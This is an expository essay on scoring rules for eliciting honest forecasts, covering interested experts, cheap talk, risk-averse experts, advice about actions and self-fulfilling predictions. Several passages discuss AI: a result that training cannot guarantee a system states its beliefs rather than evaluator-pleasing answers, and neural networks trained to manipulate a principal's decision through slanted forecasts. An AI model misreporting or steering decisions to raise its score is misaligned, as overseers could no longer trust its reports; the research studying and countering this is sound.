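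A principal can less easily plead ignorance of a motive it created. In Lovén and Tarkoma's model, an AI agent reports how confident it is that an action will succeed. The principal pays it for accuracy and also uses the report to decide whether the agent may act. If the agent values permission, it gains more from a high report than a low one because of the approval rule the principal wrote. An oil company that promotes its optimistic geologists is in much the same situation. In such cases the principal knows at least the direction of *V*, and a design that left it out would ignore information the principal already has.

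Strict propriety can also be proved without any information about the expert. In a recent example, *Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight* (Lovén, 2026), an expert reports a single number that describes how much better their private information is than a public baseline, and the principal scores the probabilities that this number implies. The honest number has the highest expected score by Hölder's inequality, a standard inequality about averages. The proof works separately for each expert, so the principal doesn't need to assume anything about which kinds of expert are common.

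The principal also loses very little by imposing the condition when only the score matters to the expert. This strengthens the case for starting there, since ease of proof would be a poor reason by itself: a condition can be easy to prove and irrelevant. *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition* (2023), a study of how a principal can learn to pay for research, restricts its search to proper rules and shows that the best of them does as well as the best rule of any kind. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) helps to explain why by describing how to convert any rule into a proper one. The principal asks for the expert's belief, works out which report would have paid that expert best under the original rule, and pays accordingly. The expert gains nothing by reporting strategically, because the principal already chooses the best-paying report for the stated belief.

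Applied to the linear payment, the conversion treats a report of 0.6 as a report of 1, and pays $100 for rain and nothing for a dry day. The result is the earlier rule that pays $100 if the report put more than one half on what happened and nothing if it put less. That rule is proper but not strictly proper. Adding a little of the quadratic score makes it strictly proper at almost no expense. The conversion can be impractical for complicated rules, because finding the expert's best report may take too much computation. It would also work for an expert with an outside motive, but only if the principal knew the motive, because the principal would have to work out that expert's best lie.

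Designers can also use the condition to reject a proposal early. Oesterheld and colleagues study forecasts that influence the events they predict, and they look for scores under which the best report stays close to the expert's belief. They reject *regularisation*, a remedy from the machine learning literature that adds a penalty to steer predictions away from certain values, because the resulting score would be improper even for forecasts that influence nothing. A penalty that depends only on the report is mathematically the same as an outside motive, except that the designer supplies it, so the argument about slopes applies unchanged. They could therefore rule out regularisation by checking the case of a disinterested expert with no influence, before anyone had to model the influence.

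Failing the test is a serious defect if the mechanism might be used by disinterested experts, or by experts whose motives could bias their reports in either direction. It may not be a defect if the principal is dealing with one expert whose stake is known exactly.

Under a design that passes the test, every lie lowers the expert's expected payment by an amount the principal can compare with a motive discovered later. Suppose the principal never learns what the expert wants but is confident that, apart from the payment, no report is worth over δ dollars more to the expert than any other. The expert will then give up at most δ of expected payment by misreporting. Under the quadratic rule, reporting *r* with a belief of *q* costs the expert λ(*r* − *q*)² in expected payment, so the report must lie within √(δ/λ) of the belief. If λ is $100 and δ is $1, the report can't be more than 0.1 from the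 belief. Boutilier derives similar bounds for general curves from their curvature.

This is probably the best reason for the order of work, because it remains useful after outside motives enter. But strict propriety alone supports it less than it supports the other reasons. A flat fee plus one cent of quadratic score is strictly proper, yet under it the same $1 motive could move the report anywhere between 0 and 1, so the principal also needs the cost curve and an estimate of δ.

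Lovén and Tarkoma write that their question "starts after a truthful elicitation mechanism is in place". Boutilier criticises the usual assumption that the expert is disinterested, but also begins with the standard theorem about convex curves and then corrects for the expert's stake. Both papers treat the disinterested case as part of the larger problem.

### Models that begin with the motive

Economists have also started with a sender who wants something from a receiver and gets no score. The best-known model is in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). The sender knows a number and sends a message that does not itself affect either party's payoff, and the receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. Economists call this *cheap talk*, and it corresponds to λ = 0 in the notation above.

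A geologist might know the chance of oil at a site, while the company considers every chance from 0 to 1 equally likely. The company wants to commit a share of its budget equal to that chance, and the geologist wants it to commit 0.1 more. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the share committed and the share it wants. If the company took reports literally, the geologist would add 0.1 to each. The company would then subtract 0.1, and the geologist would add more. The geologist therefore can't credibly report an exact chance, but can credibly report a range. The geologist calls a site "poor" if the chance is below 0.3 and "promising" if it is above, and the company commits 0.15 or 0.65, the averages of the two ranges. At exactly 0.3 the geologist would like 0.4, which is equally far from both, so the geologist prefers 0.15 when the chance is lower and 0.65 when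 it is higher, and has no reason to switch messages.

With a preference gap of 0.1, no arrangement can have three informative messages. With a gap of 0.02 there can be at most five, and with a gap of 0.25 or more the company learns nothing. Crawford and Sobel proved the general pattern, in which the sender reveals only which interval the number lies in. They also showed that, under further assumptions, the sender conveys more information when the two parties' preferences are closer. The theorem was correct, but Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found and repaired incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist.

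The cheap talk model explains how listeners respond to a report *r*, which λ*S* + *V* takes as given. *V*(*r*) depends on that response, and listeners who know the expert's motive respond differently from those who don't. Cheap talk solves for the report and the response together, so a company can use it to calculate how much it could learn from a biased geologist without paying for accuracy. To do this, the company needs to know what the geologist wants.

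*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) connects the two approaches by adding a cost that grows with the size of the lie. The cost might come from audits, the effort of falsifying figures, or a dislike of lying. One of Kartik's examples is a stock analyst whose firm does business with the company under review. This pushes the analyst towards optimism, but exaggeration is costly if the analyst's pay or reputation depends on accuracy.

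In the equilibria Kartik studies, almost every sender exaggerates. The receiver can still work out low values exactly, because the receiver knows how much to subtract. Senders with values near the top run out of room to exaggerate and bunch together on the highest messages. Exaggeration does not systematically deceive the receiver, but no sender gains by stopping alone, because the receiver would discount an honest statement too. As the cost of lying grows, reports approach the truth. As it shrinks towards zero, exaggeration becomes extreme and more senders bunch together. A principal who scores reports is in effect choosing this cost. But the model assumes that only the sender's value is private, and that both sides know how strongly the sender wants to exaggerate.

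Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, instead assume that the sender can't misreport and study which information the sender chooses to produce. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction, and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 0.3. The prosecutor chooses an investigation and must by law report the result fully and truthfully.

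The judge always acquits without an investigation and convicts 30 percent of the time with a perfect one. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent defendants. It incriminates 60 percent of defendants overall, half of whom are guilty, and the judge convicts everyone it incriminates. The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation but still can't do better than to convict.

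Honest reporting is therefore compatible with a great deal of influence. Kamenica and Gentzkow say that their assumption lets them set aside the problem of incentive compatibility, which scoring rules address. The two theories can be combined. Suppose the prosecutor also receives λ times a quadratic score for the reported chance of guilt, paid once the truth comes out. With a perfect investigation, the prosecutor always gets the full score of 1. With the slanted one, the score is 1 when the investigation clears someone and 0.75 when it doesn't, an average of 0.85. Choosing the slanted investigation therefore lowers the prosecutor's expected reward from the score by 0.15λ and raises the chance of conviction by 0.3, so the prosecutor will prefer the perfect investigation if λ is more than twice the value of a conviction. The score affects this choice because its expected value is a convex function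 of belief, and Kamenica and Gentzkow show that full disclosure is optimal for a sender whose payoff has that shape.

Predictions in these models depend on the details of the motive. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that making the sender's and receiver's preferences more similar can reduce communication, whereas Crawford and Sobel find that it helps. Which result applies depends on whether the sender can commit to an investigation in advance. A principal who knows the motive and the setting can use such a model to predict what an expert will say, or which evidence will appear. Even without knowing either, the principal can check whether the payment itself encourages lying and calculate how much each lie would cost the expert.

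### Objections

An expert who cares about honesty for its own sake might not need a score. In the notation above, this expert's *V* depends on the belief as well as the report, and drops whenever the two differ. A flat fee is then enough, even though it isn't strictly proper. Such people may be common, and Kartik cites experiments in which people seemed to dislike lying even when they lost nothing by it. A principal who could reliably hire them would have little use for scoring rules as incentives. If the principal can't tell them apart from others, everyone can be paid by a strictly proper rule, and the honest experts will still report honestly. This assumes that being paid for accuracy doesn't weaken their attachment to honesty, which experiments would have to test.

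A different difficulty arises when the principal knows the expert's stake. Boutilier proves that the payment that makes honesty optimal is then a proper score minus that stake, and this payment may not be a proper score on its own. The mayor would do better to deduct the hall owner's $5 from a quadratic score than to pay the score unadjusted. For a single expert with a known motive, the necessary and sufficient condition is that the total, λ*S* + *V*, be strictly proper. The theorem about convex curves applies to this total just as it did to the score. Requiring the payment alone to be strictly proper makes sense when the principal has no reliable figure to deduct.

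A more troubling objection is that the quadratic rule barely penalises reports close to the truth. The penalty grows with the square of the misreport, so the penalty curve is flat at the honest report. Suppose *V* rises steadily, by *v* dollars for each unit added to the report. Overstating the belief by *d* gains *vd* and loses λ*d*². However small *v* is, the gain exceeds the loss for small enough *d*, and the best exaggeration is *v*/2λ. Lovén and Tarkoma show that, for smooth scores in general, a small motive shifts the report in proportion to its size, while the lost score grows only with the square of the motive. They also calculate that the number of forecasts needed to detect an exaggeration from outcomes is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so halving the exaggeration quadruples the number needed.

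Boutilier defines a class of rules under which the loss from misreporting is at least proportional to the size of the misreport, but no payment rule can have this property at every belief. If one did, honesty would remain optimal everywhere under a gently rising *V*, which the argument about slopes rules out. The general bounds that rely on curvature still hold, but they allow small distortions. Lovén and Tarkoma mention a score with a kink at the truthful report that can avoid this problem, but it isn't an average of payments over outcomes.

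The objection is therefore correct, and a strictly proper payment can limit exaggeration by an interested expert but can't eliminate it. How much this matters depends on how the expert's gain varies with the report. The mayor's forecaster gains only if the forecast reaches 0.7, so someone who believes 0.2 has no reason to shade it. Boutilier points out that the temptation is greatest near the threshold where the principal switches decisions, and that a principal who has set the threshold well is almost indifferent between the two decisions there. The mayor therefore loses little by renting a hall when the forecaster believes 0.68 but reports 0.7. This doesn't protect a farmer who takes the same forecast at face value.

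People may still read too much into a proof. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) observes that scoring rules appeal to researchers because they are supposed to reveal a belief from a single choice. An ordinary scoring rule can do this only if the expert is risk-neutral and values money equally whichever outcome occurs. The paper calls reliance on such unstated assumptions perhaps the biggest pitfall in paying people for their beliefs. A geologist who owns shares in the oil company violates the assumption about money, since a dollar may be worth less to the geologist after a discovery has made them rich. Liu and Saona note that even without such a stake, a rule that is proper for a risk-neutral expert can fail for a risk-averse one.

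Scoring also works only for questions whose answers the principal eventually sees. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study AI systems trained to answer questions when developers can check only some of the answers. In their example, the system reads weather reports containing temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers can check its answers about those, but they also want to ask whether the sun was shining, which nobody measured. A system that states its own beliefs and one that gives whatever answer an evaluator would mark as true can behave identically throughout training. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest system, even if all the feedback is correct, so rewarding honest answers to the questions developers can check does not guarantee honest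 answers to the others.

Oesterheld and colleagues call their own view of safety "simplistic" because it treats incentives to predict honestly as good and all other incentives as problematic. They hope that later work will draw finer distinctions. Their results show why these are needed, because when a forecast can make itself come true, several forecasts may each be honest once announced, and a proper score can still give the expert a strong preference among them.

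Strict propriety can still serve as a first test, provided that designers state which experts the result covers. Lovén does this alongside the proof of honest reporting, limiting the guarantee to agents that maximise the expected score. Lovén adds that objectives that include other incentives "can break properness" and are outside the paper's scope.

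## Designs that fail even when nobody wants to deceive

The experts in this section want the highest payment and have no outside motive, so *V* is the same for every report. Even so, a payment that looks strictly proper can reward a false report if the expert doesn't value every dollar equally or if the report affects the outcome. The standard definition of expected score excludes both cases. A designer can find this fault on paper before modelling any motive to deceive.

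### Experts who dislike risk

Suppose an investor pays an analyst $100 times the quadratic score for the probability that a project will succeed. An analyst who believes 0.75 and reports it receives $93.75 if the project succeeds and $43.75 if it fails, an average of $81.25. Reporting 0.5 pays $75 either way. Liu and Saona use this example to show that an analyst who dislikes risk enough will report 0.5 to get the certain $75. A less cautious analyst will misreport by less. If the analyst's satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment, so that $100 is worth only twice as much as $25, the best report is about 0.69.

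Reports move towards the middle under this rule because a report of one half carries no risk. Chambers, Healy and Lambert (2019), in *Proper Scoring Rules with General Preferences*, cover the general case. On the graph of expected payment against belief, the curve *G* is lowest at the report that pays the same amount for every outcome. A cautious expert reports a value between their belief and that lowest point, and an expert who cares only about the worst possible payment always reports the lowest point. The lowest point needn't be in the middle. A rule that pays 2*r* − *r*² if the project succeeds and −*r*² if it fails is also strictly proper, but its riskless report is 0, so caution would make an expert understate the chance of success.

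If the principal knows how the expert values money, a simple fix suggested by Winkler in 1969 is available. The principal treats any strictly proper score as an amount of satisfaction and pays the sum of money that produces it. For the square-root analyst, this means squaring the quadratic score before multiplying it by $100. An honest report of 0.75 then pays $87.89 for success and $19.14 for failure, while a report of 0.5 pays a certain $56.25. Taking square roots gives an average satisfaction of 8.125 for the honest report and 7.5 for the safe one. Honesty is now the analyst's best choice because the analyst's satisfaction is proportional to the quadratic score.

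The repair works only for analysts with the attitude to risk it was designed for. Under the squared payment, a risk-neutral analyst who also put the probability of success at 0.75 would expect $70.70 from reporting honestly and $75 from claiming to be certain of success. Any risk-neutral analyst who put the probability above two thirds would claim certainty.

A principal who knows exactly how the expert values money may still not get honest reports. Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, considers people who also give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Under one standard formula, with its distortion parameter set at 0.6, an expert who believes 0.9 acts on a weight of 0.70 and will report 0.70, even if the payment corrects perfectly for how the expert values money. Carvalho suggests measuring the distortion on events whose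 probabilities everyone knows, then undoing it in later reports. Chambers and colleagues similarly show that for two common families of risk preferences, the principal can leave the payment unchanged and work back from the report to the belief.

Liu and Saona's paper, from November 2026, extends the theorem about curves and tangents to experts with *exponential utility*, whose attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on how much money they already have. Such an expert values a payment of *s* at −e^(−θ*s*), where θ measures risk aversion, and so wants to minimise the average of e^(−θ*s*). If we plot this average against the expert's belief, each report again gives a straight line, but the expert now chooses the lowest line instead of the highest. The lower edge of a collection of lines is *concave*, meaning it bends downward or stays straight. Liu and Saona prove that a rule is proper for this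 expert exactly when its transformed payments are tangents to a positive concave curve. When payments are capped, the rule that best rewards research has a curve shaped like an upside-down V, with its tip at the expert's starting belief.

This design requires the principal to know θ. Liu and Saona looked for rules that are proper for every θ at once and found almost none. An extremely cautious expert compares only the worst payments, so every report short of certainty must have the same worst payment. All the reports that pay more for success must then pay the same amount for it, since otherwise everyone would pick the one that pays most. Apart from payments that ignore the report, this leaves only a fixed prize for naming the outcome that occurs and a smaller fixed amount for naming the other. The principal learns only which side of one half the belief is on, as the news channel did with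 its linear payment.

In theory, a principal can avoid the problem by paying in chances to win a fixed prize instead of in money, which experimenters have tried in the laboratory. Savage thought the assumption of constant value "presumably tolerable" for moderate sums. That may be true of a few dollars, but the assumption is less safe for an analyst's annual bonus.

### Advice about which action to take

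Suppose a company will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever an expert rates as more likely to make a profit. It pays the expert $100 times the quadratic score of the forecast for the investment it chooses. The expert believes that solar has a 0.5 chance of profit and wind a 0.25 chance. Honest forecasts lead the company to choose solar, and the expert expects to earn $75. If the expert instead reports 0.2 for solar and stays honest about wind, the company chooses wind and the expert expects to earn $81.25. Nobody will discover that the solar forecast was false, because the company never invests in solar.

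This expert has nothing against solar, but a 0.25 chance is easier to forecast than a coin toss, and the expert is paid more for extreme beliefs. The same incentive that gave the meteorologist a reason to do research gives this expert a reason to steer the company into an investment that will probably lose money.

The probabilities come from an example by the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. They showed in 2010 that if the principal chooses by a fixed rule, with no element of chance, no payment is strictly proper for the whole set of forecasts. Two experts who agree about solar but disagree about wind expect the same payment from any given report that leads the company to choose solar, so the company can't give both of them a strict reason to state their own opinion of wind.

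*Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) uses a weaker standard called *quasi-strict propriety*. It requires that the expert never gains by lying and has a strict incentive to be honest about any action the principal might actually take. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) restates the 2010 result as showing that no *symmetric* rule meets even this weaker standard when the principal always picks the action with the best forecast. A symmetric rule, such as the quadratic or logarithmic score, treats all outcomes alike, so it pays the expert as much for a predictable loss as for a predictable profit.

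The rule that Chen and Kash derive for a principal who wants the highest chance of success is the lopsided one from above, which pays 2*r* − *r*² for a profit and −*r*² for a loss. The quadratic score pays exactly the same for a profit and 1 more for a loss. Subtracting that 1 makes no difference to an expert who forecasts the weather, because the deduction depends only on the outcome. It makes a great deal of difference to an expert who can influence the choice. In units of $100, honesty about both investments now has an expected payment of $25, and steering the company to wind has an expected payment of $6.25. (The company can add a flat fee to avoid charging the expert for a loss.)

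Letting several experts correct one another in a market doesn't remove the temptation to misreport. In 1999, Robin Hanson proposed that a principal could run one prediction market for each possible action and cancel the trades in every market except the one for the action taken. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how the last trader can exploit this. Suppose a company is choosing between solar and wind, and the market forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. Each trader is paid for improving on the previous forecast. The last trader agrees about wind but believes the chance for solar is only 1/3. If the trader reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the trader instead claims that wind has no chance at all, the company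 stays with solar and the trader collects the reward for correcting the solar forecast.

### Selling the expert a share of the result

The conflict can be much worse when there are more than two outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate this with a version of the quadratic score that pays twice the probability given to the outcome that occurs, minus the sum of the squares of all stated probabilities. Suppose the best action leads to one of *m* equally likely outcomes. An honest forecast gives each a probability of 1/*m* and scores 2/*m* − 1/*m* = 1/*m*. An honest forecast for a bad action whose outcome is certain scores 1. With ten outcomes, the expert earns ten times as much by recommending the bad action.

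Their remedy is to offer the expert shares in the principal's project at a rising price. Suppose each share pays $1 if the company's investment makes a profit, and the first costs half a cent, the second one cent, and so on. An expert who recommends solar and believes 0.5 will buy 100 shares, because the hundredth costs 50 cents and the next would cost more than it is worth. The shares cost about $25 in total and pay $50 on average. An expert who recommended wind would want only 50 shares and would expect to make about $6. The expert therefore recommends solar, and the company can read the expert's belief from the number of shares sold. (This is the lopsided rule again, in the form of a price list.)

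Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every proper rule for paying an adviser amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the project. When there are several advisers, the principal must stop them from short-selling, since someone who profits from the project's failure has a reason to recommend a bad action.

Under this remedy, the principal can strictly reward honesty about only one feature of the recommended action's outcome, its expected value to the principal. Suppose a steady project and a risky one have the same expected profit. If an honest forecast of the steady project earned the expert more, the expert would still recommend it even if its expected profit fell slightly below the risky one's. The payments must therefore be equal, so they can't also reward an accurate account of the risk. A company can ask the expert for its chance of bankruptcy, but it can't pay for an accurate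 answer without weakening the incentive to recommend the best action.

A principal can do better if they know a minimum gap between the expected gains of any two actions. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, assume that this gap is larger than a known amount Δ and that the principal's gain always lies between 0 and 1. The principal pays the expert the gain itself, plus Δ times a strictly proper score that also lies between 0 and 1. Recommending a worse action lowers the first part of the expert's expected payment by more than Δ, and the second part can't make up the loss. The score can therefore reward a full and honest forecast for the chosen action without giving the expert a reason to recommend a worse one. They suggest that a principal might be confident of such a gap when the decision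 is about a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign.

Hudson raises a more practical difficulty with shares, which require the principal to specify in advance what every outcome is worth. This is often hard, and some outcomes might change the principal's preferences or ability to report them.

### Acting at random

Chen and colleagues keep an ordinary strictly proper score but make the decision partly random. The principal gives every action some chance of selection, and divides the score by the probability of the action it takes. Suppose the company invests in the option with the better forecast with probability 0.9, and in the other with probability 0.1. It then scores the forecast for the less favoured option only a tenth of the time but multiplies that score by ten, so on average both forecasts count in full. An expert who believes 0.5 for solar and 0.25 for wind expects $75 + $81.25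 = $156.25 from honest reports, whichever option the company favours. Reporting 0.2 for solar would make the company favour wind, but would lower the expert's expected payment by $9.

They compare the principal to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question in each exam. If the assistant might pick any question, and divides its mark by the chance of picking it, students have no reason to neglect the questions that the assistant is less likely to pick.

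The principal can make the chance of taking a bad action as small as it likes, but Chen and colleagues prove that the chance can't be zero in a market and almost never can be with a single expert. A small chance also means a large payment. If the company built wind power only 1 percent of the time, it would owe the honest expert $8,125 on average each time it did so, even though it had ignored the expert's advice. Hudson doubts that people can commit to sufficiently bad actions. A hospital, for example, could hardly give 1 percent of its patients the wrong treatment to keep its forecasters honest. Hudson also doubts that people know exactly how likely they are to take each action.

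### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The company's expert influences events only by changing one decision, but a published forecast can influence them through anyone who reads it. Boeken and colleagues point out that McCarthy ruled this out in his 1956 paper by assuming that neither the forecaster nor the client "can influence the predicted event". Without that assumption, the subject becomes *performative prediction*, the study of predictions that change the probability of the outcome they predict.

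Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper that publishes a forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run. Some readers will withdraw their money if the forecast is high, which makes a run more likely. Suppose that after a forecast of *r* the chance of a run is

*f*(*r*) = 0.3 + 0.5*r*

A forecast of 0 leaves the chance at 0.3, and a forecast of 1 raises it to 0.8. The expert knows this, so after a forecast *r* is published, the expert believes the chance is *f*(*r*) = 0.3 + 0.5*r*. A report is therefore honest only if *r* = *f*(*r*), which makes *r* a *fixed point* of *f*. The only fixed point here is 0.6, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

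The quadratic score has an expected value of 1 − *q* + 2*qr* − *r*² for a belief of *q*. Replacing *q* with 0.3 + 0.5*r* gives

1 − 0.3 − 0.5*r* + 0.6*r* + *r*² − *r*² = 0.7 + 0.1*r*

The squared terms cancel, so the expected payment rises in a straight line with the report, and the expert's best report is 1. At $100 per unit, that report has an expected payment of $80, compared with $76 for the honest 0.6. The expert announces that a run is certain while believing that its chance is 0.8. Misstating a belief of 0.8 as 1 costs $4, as it would under any quadratic payment of this size. But a run with a chance of 0.8 is easier to forecast than one with a chance of 0.6, which adds $8 to the expected payment. The newspaper has published a false forecast and made the run more likely, though the expert had no interest in the bank.

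The distortion is smaller when the forecast has less influence. If the chance of a run is 0.48 + 0.2*r*, the fixed point is again 0.6, but the expert's best report is about 0.633, and the resulting belief is about 0.607. For a yes-or-no event under the quadratic score, Oesterheld and colleagues show that the gap between report and belief is at most the slope of *f* times the report's distance from one half.

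No strictly proper rule avoids the problem altogether. For any such rule and any forecast short of certainty, there is a case in which that forecast is the only fixed point, its influence is limited, and some other report still has a higher expected score. If the function *f* is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the probability that an honest report short of certainty is optimal is zero. A small departure from the truth barely lowers the expected score, so the expert will depart slightly from a fixed point whenever that shifts events toward outcomes that score better.

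A principal who knows a limit on how much the forecast can influence the outcome can reduce the error through the choice of rule. With two outcomes, the error can be as small as the principal wants, but Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has stakes that vary enormously from one belief to another. In their example, the principal pays an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When influence is weak, the smallest error a principal can guarantee grows at least in proportion to the influence.

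To see how large the errors might be, they simulated 1,000 random linear influence functions for forecasts over five outcomes, and obtained results for 948. Under the quadratic score, the average distance between the best report and the resulting belief was 0.100, with a standard deviation of 0.077. Moving about seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another would produce an error of that size. But the random functions gave forecasts a good deal of influence, so the average may be a poor guide to the errors of a forecaster with few readers.

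Some functions have several fixed points, and the choice of scoring rule then affects which one the forecaster prefers. In the original version of the bank example, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would all come true, so all three are honest reports. The quadratic score pays an expected $91 for either 0.1 or 0.9. A lopsided rule that pays 2*r* − *r*² (in hundreds of dollars) if the run occurs and −*r*² if it doesn't pays an expected $81 for 0.9 but only $1 for 0.1. A newspaper that used this rule would give its forecaster a strong reason to want the bank to fail.

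### Removing the reward for predictability

Honesty can be restored if the forecaster treats the current chance of a run as given. In the first bank example, a forecaster who starts from a report of 0 sees a chance of 0.3 and reports that. The chance then rises to 0.45, and further updates give 0.525, 0.5625 and so on towards 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several machine-learning procedures work this way and settle on fixed points under suitable conditions. Prediction markets also come close to fixed points if each trader is small. A designer can build the procedure into a system's training, but a human expert who has noticed their own influence has no reason to ignore it.

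Boeken and colleagues change the score so that predictability earns nothing. The principal observes the outcome on *n* occasions under the same forecast, and charges the forecaster

(*p* − *r*)² − *p*(1 − *p*)/(*n* − 1)

where *p* is the share of occasions on which the event happened. The subtracted term is the amount that chance adds to the squared gap on average. What remains, in expectation, is the squared gap between the report and the true probability that results from it. For the bank, this is 0.04 if the report is 1, and 0 if the report is 0.6, so the honest report wins. The method needs at least two observations under the same forecast, which makes it better suited to traffic jams than to bank runs.

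Sometimes there is no honest forecast to reward. A prediction of many Covid-19 cases may lead a government to impose social distancing and prevent them, while a prediction of few cases may lead it to do nothing and let many occur. Boeken and colleagues suggest asking for two forecasts, one for each policy, because each question can have a correct answer that doesn't depend on the forecast. But the government still chooses a policy after seeing the answers, so the solar company's problem comes back. In their traffic example, a forecaster who finds Route A hard to predict announces a terrible jam there. Every driver then takes Route B, and the forecaster earns a good score for forecasting Route B accurately.

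### Two experts paid against each other

Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is above 70 percent. One type of patient has a 90 percent chance of dying without the extra care and a 20 percent chance with it. An expert who gives a single forecast does best by saying exactly 70 percent, the highest figure that doesn't trigger the extra care. Asking for a separate forecast for each treatment doesn't help. Under a quadratic rule that pays up to $100, honest forecasts lead to the extra care and an expected payment of $84. An expert who falsely claims that the extra care would raise the chance of death above 90 percent prevents that care and has an expected payment of $91.

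Hudson's solution is to ask two experts and pay each their own score minus the other's. A treatment that makes the outcome easier to predict raises both scores by the same amount, so the difference doesn't change. Each expert's expected payment is therefore the expected score the other loses by misreporting, minus the expected score they lose by misreporting themselves. An honest expert loses no expected score this way, so they can't expect to lose money whichever treatment the unit chooses.

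When the experts' forecasts conflict, the unit in Hudson's main version chooses the action with the single most favourable forecast from either expert. Suppose one expert honestly reports a 20 percent chance of death with extra care, and the other reports 95 percent. The unit provides the care, and the dishonest expert expects to lose $56.25 to the honest one. An expert who exaggerates the benefits of a bad treatment also loses, because the unit tries that treatment and scores the exaggerated forecast.

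An *equilibrium* is a set of reports where neither expert can gain by changing only their own. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the principal takes the best action, without having to randomise or assign a value to each outcome. Among symmetric rules, only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve this. The experts still have only a weak incentive to be honest about actions that the principal doesn't take.

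The proof also assumes that both experts know the same things. If one knew more, that expert would expect to gain most from the actions the other was most wrong about, and might try to steer the principal towards them.

Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated principal tended to choose the actions with the best forecasts. Hudson trained other networks to make those forecasts and let the training take account of how a forecast would change the principal's choice. Networks trained with an ordinary score became very accurate about the chosen action. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the principal stopped benefiting from further training. With zero-sum scores, accuracy across all the actions kept improving, and so did the principal's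 results.

In one version of the experiment, each network competed against an exact copy of itself. In another, Hudson switched off random parts of the network so that it produced two different forecasts, a rough test of what happens when experts disagree. The two versions performed similarly. Zero-sum scoring also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it, and the version with differing forecasts did so faster than training that removed the incentive to manipulate. The experiment supports the theory but doesn't show how often the problem arises elsewhere, because the simulated world was small and Hudson deliberately built the problem into it.

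### Choosing which outcomes to mention

All these schemes assume that the principal has already listed the outcomes that matter. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026) ask in *Decision-Relevant Predictions* whether a payment can make experts supply the list. In their example, a company must decide whether to replace its old software. The result may exceed the target, meet it, fall slightly short or fail badly, and the company values these outcomes at 10, 9, 5 and 0.

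| | Exceeds target | Meets target | Minor failure | Major failure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 7.6 |
| New software | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 7.45 |

The company keeps the old software when it sees the chances of all four outcomes. Suppose instead that an expert reports only the chances of success and failure, and the company values each at the average of the two outcomes it covers. The company then values the old software at 7.4 and the new at 7.75, so it switches. Every number in the shorter forecast is honest, but the expert has left out that most of the new system's failures are major. Merging only the two kinds of success would have simplified the forecast without changing the decision.

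A single expert can't in general have a strict incentive to choose the right level of detail unless the principal can fully specify how it makes decisions. Sometimes no detail matters, and the best list then has a single entry that covers everything. A payment rule that elicits this list when it is right has to give it the highest score. But then the expert can submit the same list every time, even when details matter, and the principal won't know what is missing.

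Hudson and colleagues' "second opinion mechanism" can solve the problem with two experts. One expert proposes a list, and the other may split its entries into finer ones. The proposer is rewarded for a simple list. But if the finer list changes the principal's decision, the proposer loses four points to the challenger, more than the proposer could have gained by simplifying. In equilibrium, the proposer gives the simplest list for which no further detail would change the decision, and the challenger repeats it. This result also assumes that the experts have the same information.

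Hudson and colleagues first tried the mechanism on images of handwritten digits. They trained a network to reveal as few pixels as possible to a second network, which had to identify the digit. On new images it revealed an average of 34.9 pixels out of 784, and the second network was right more than 98.5 percent of the time.

They then asked language models to choose tests that would help a weaker model decide which of two computer programs was better. Claude Opus 5 supplied nearly 14 tests on average when simply asked for them. Prompts that described the scoring and told it to maximise its score produced fewer tests and better decisions than prompts that asked in ordinary words for brevity and relevance. No challenger replied and no scores were calculated in that experiment, so it shows that the description works well as an instruction, but not whether the scores would work as incentives.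 In separate training runs, eight smaller or openly available models received scores from a version of the mechanism. Six of them learned to use fewer tests, and only one became significantly worse at guiding the decision.

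## Experts who gain from being believed

Suppose the news channel's meteorologist also owns an umbrella stall. Viewers take the forecast at face value, and each extra percentage point of rain brings the stall another 20 cents of profit. The channel still pays $100 times the quadratic score. In the earlier notation λ is $100, and the outside gain *V*(*r*) is *b* · *r*, where *b* is $20, the gain from raising the report all the way from 0 to 1. As with any steady gain under this score, the best exaggeration is the gain per unit of report divided by 2λ, so a meteorologist with belief *q* reports

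*r* = *q* + *b*/(2λ)

The shift here is 20/200 = 0.1, so a belief of 0.6 becomes a report of 0.7. The exaggeration costs the meteorologist $1 in expected score and brings in $2 at the stall. Raising the report to 0.8 would cost another $3 and bring in only another $2.

Experts with beliefs up to 0.9 overstate them by 0.1, and those with beliefs above 0.9 report certainty. Under the logarithmic score, also multiplied by $100, the size of the overstatement depends on the belief. An expert who believes 0.5 reports about 0.55, one who believes 0.01 reports about 0.0125, and only those who are already certain report certainty.

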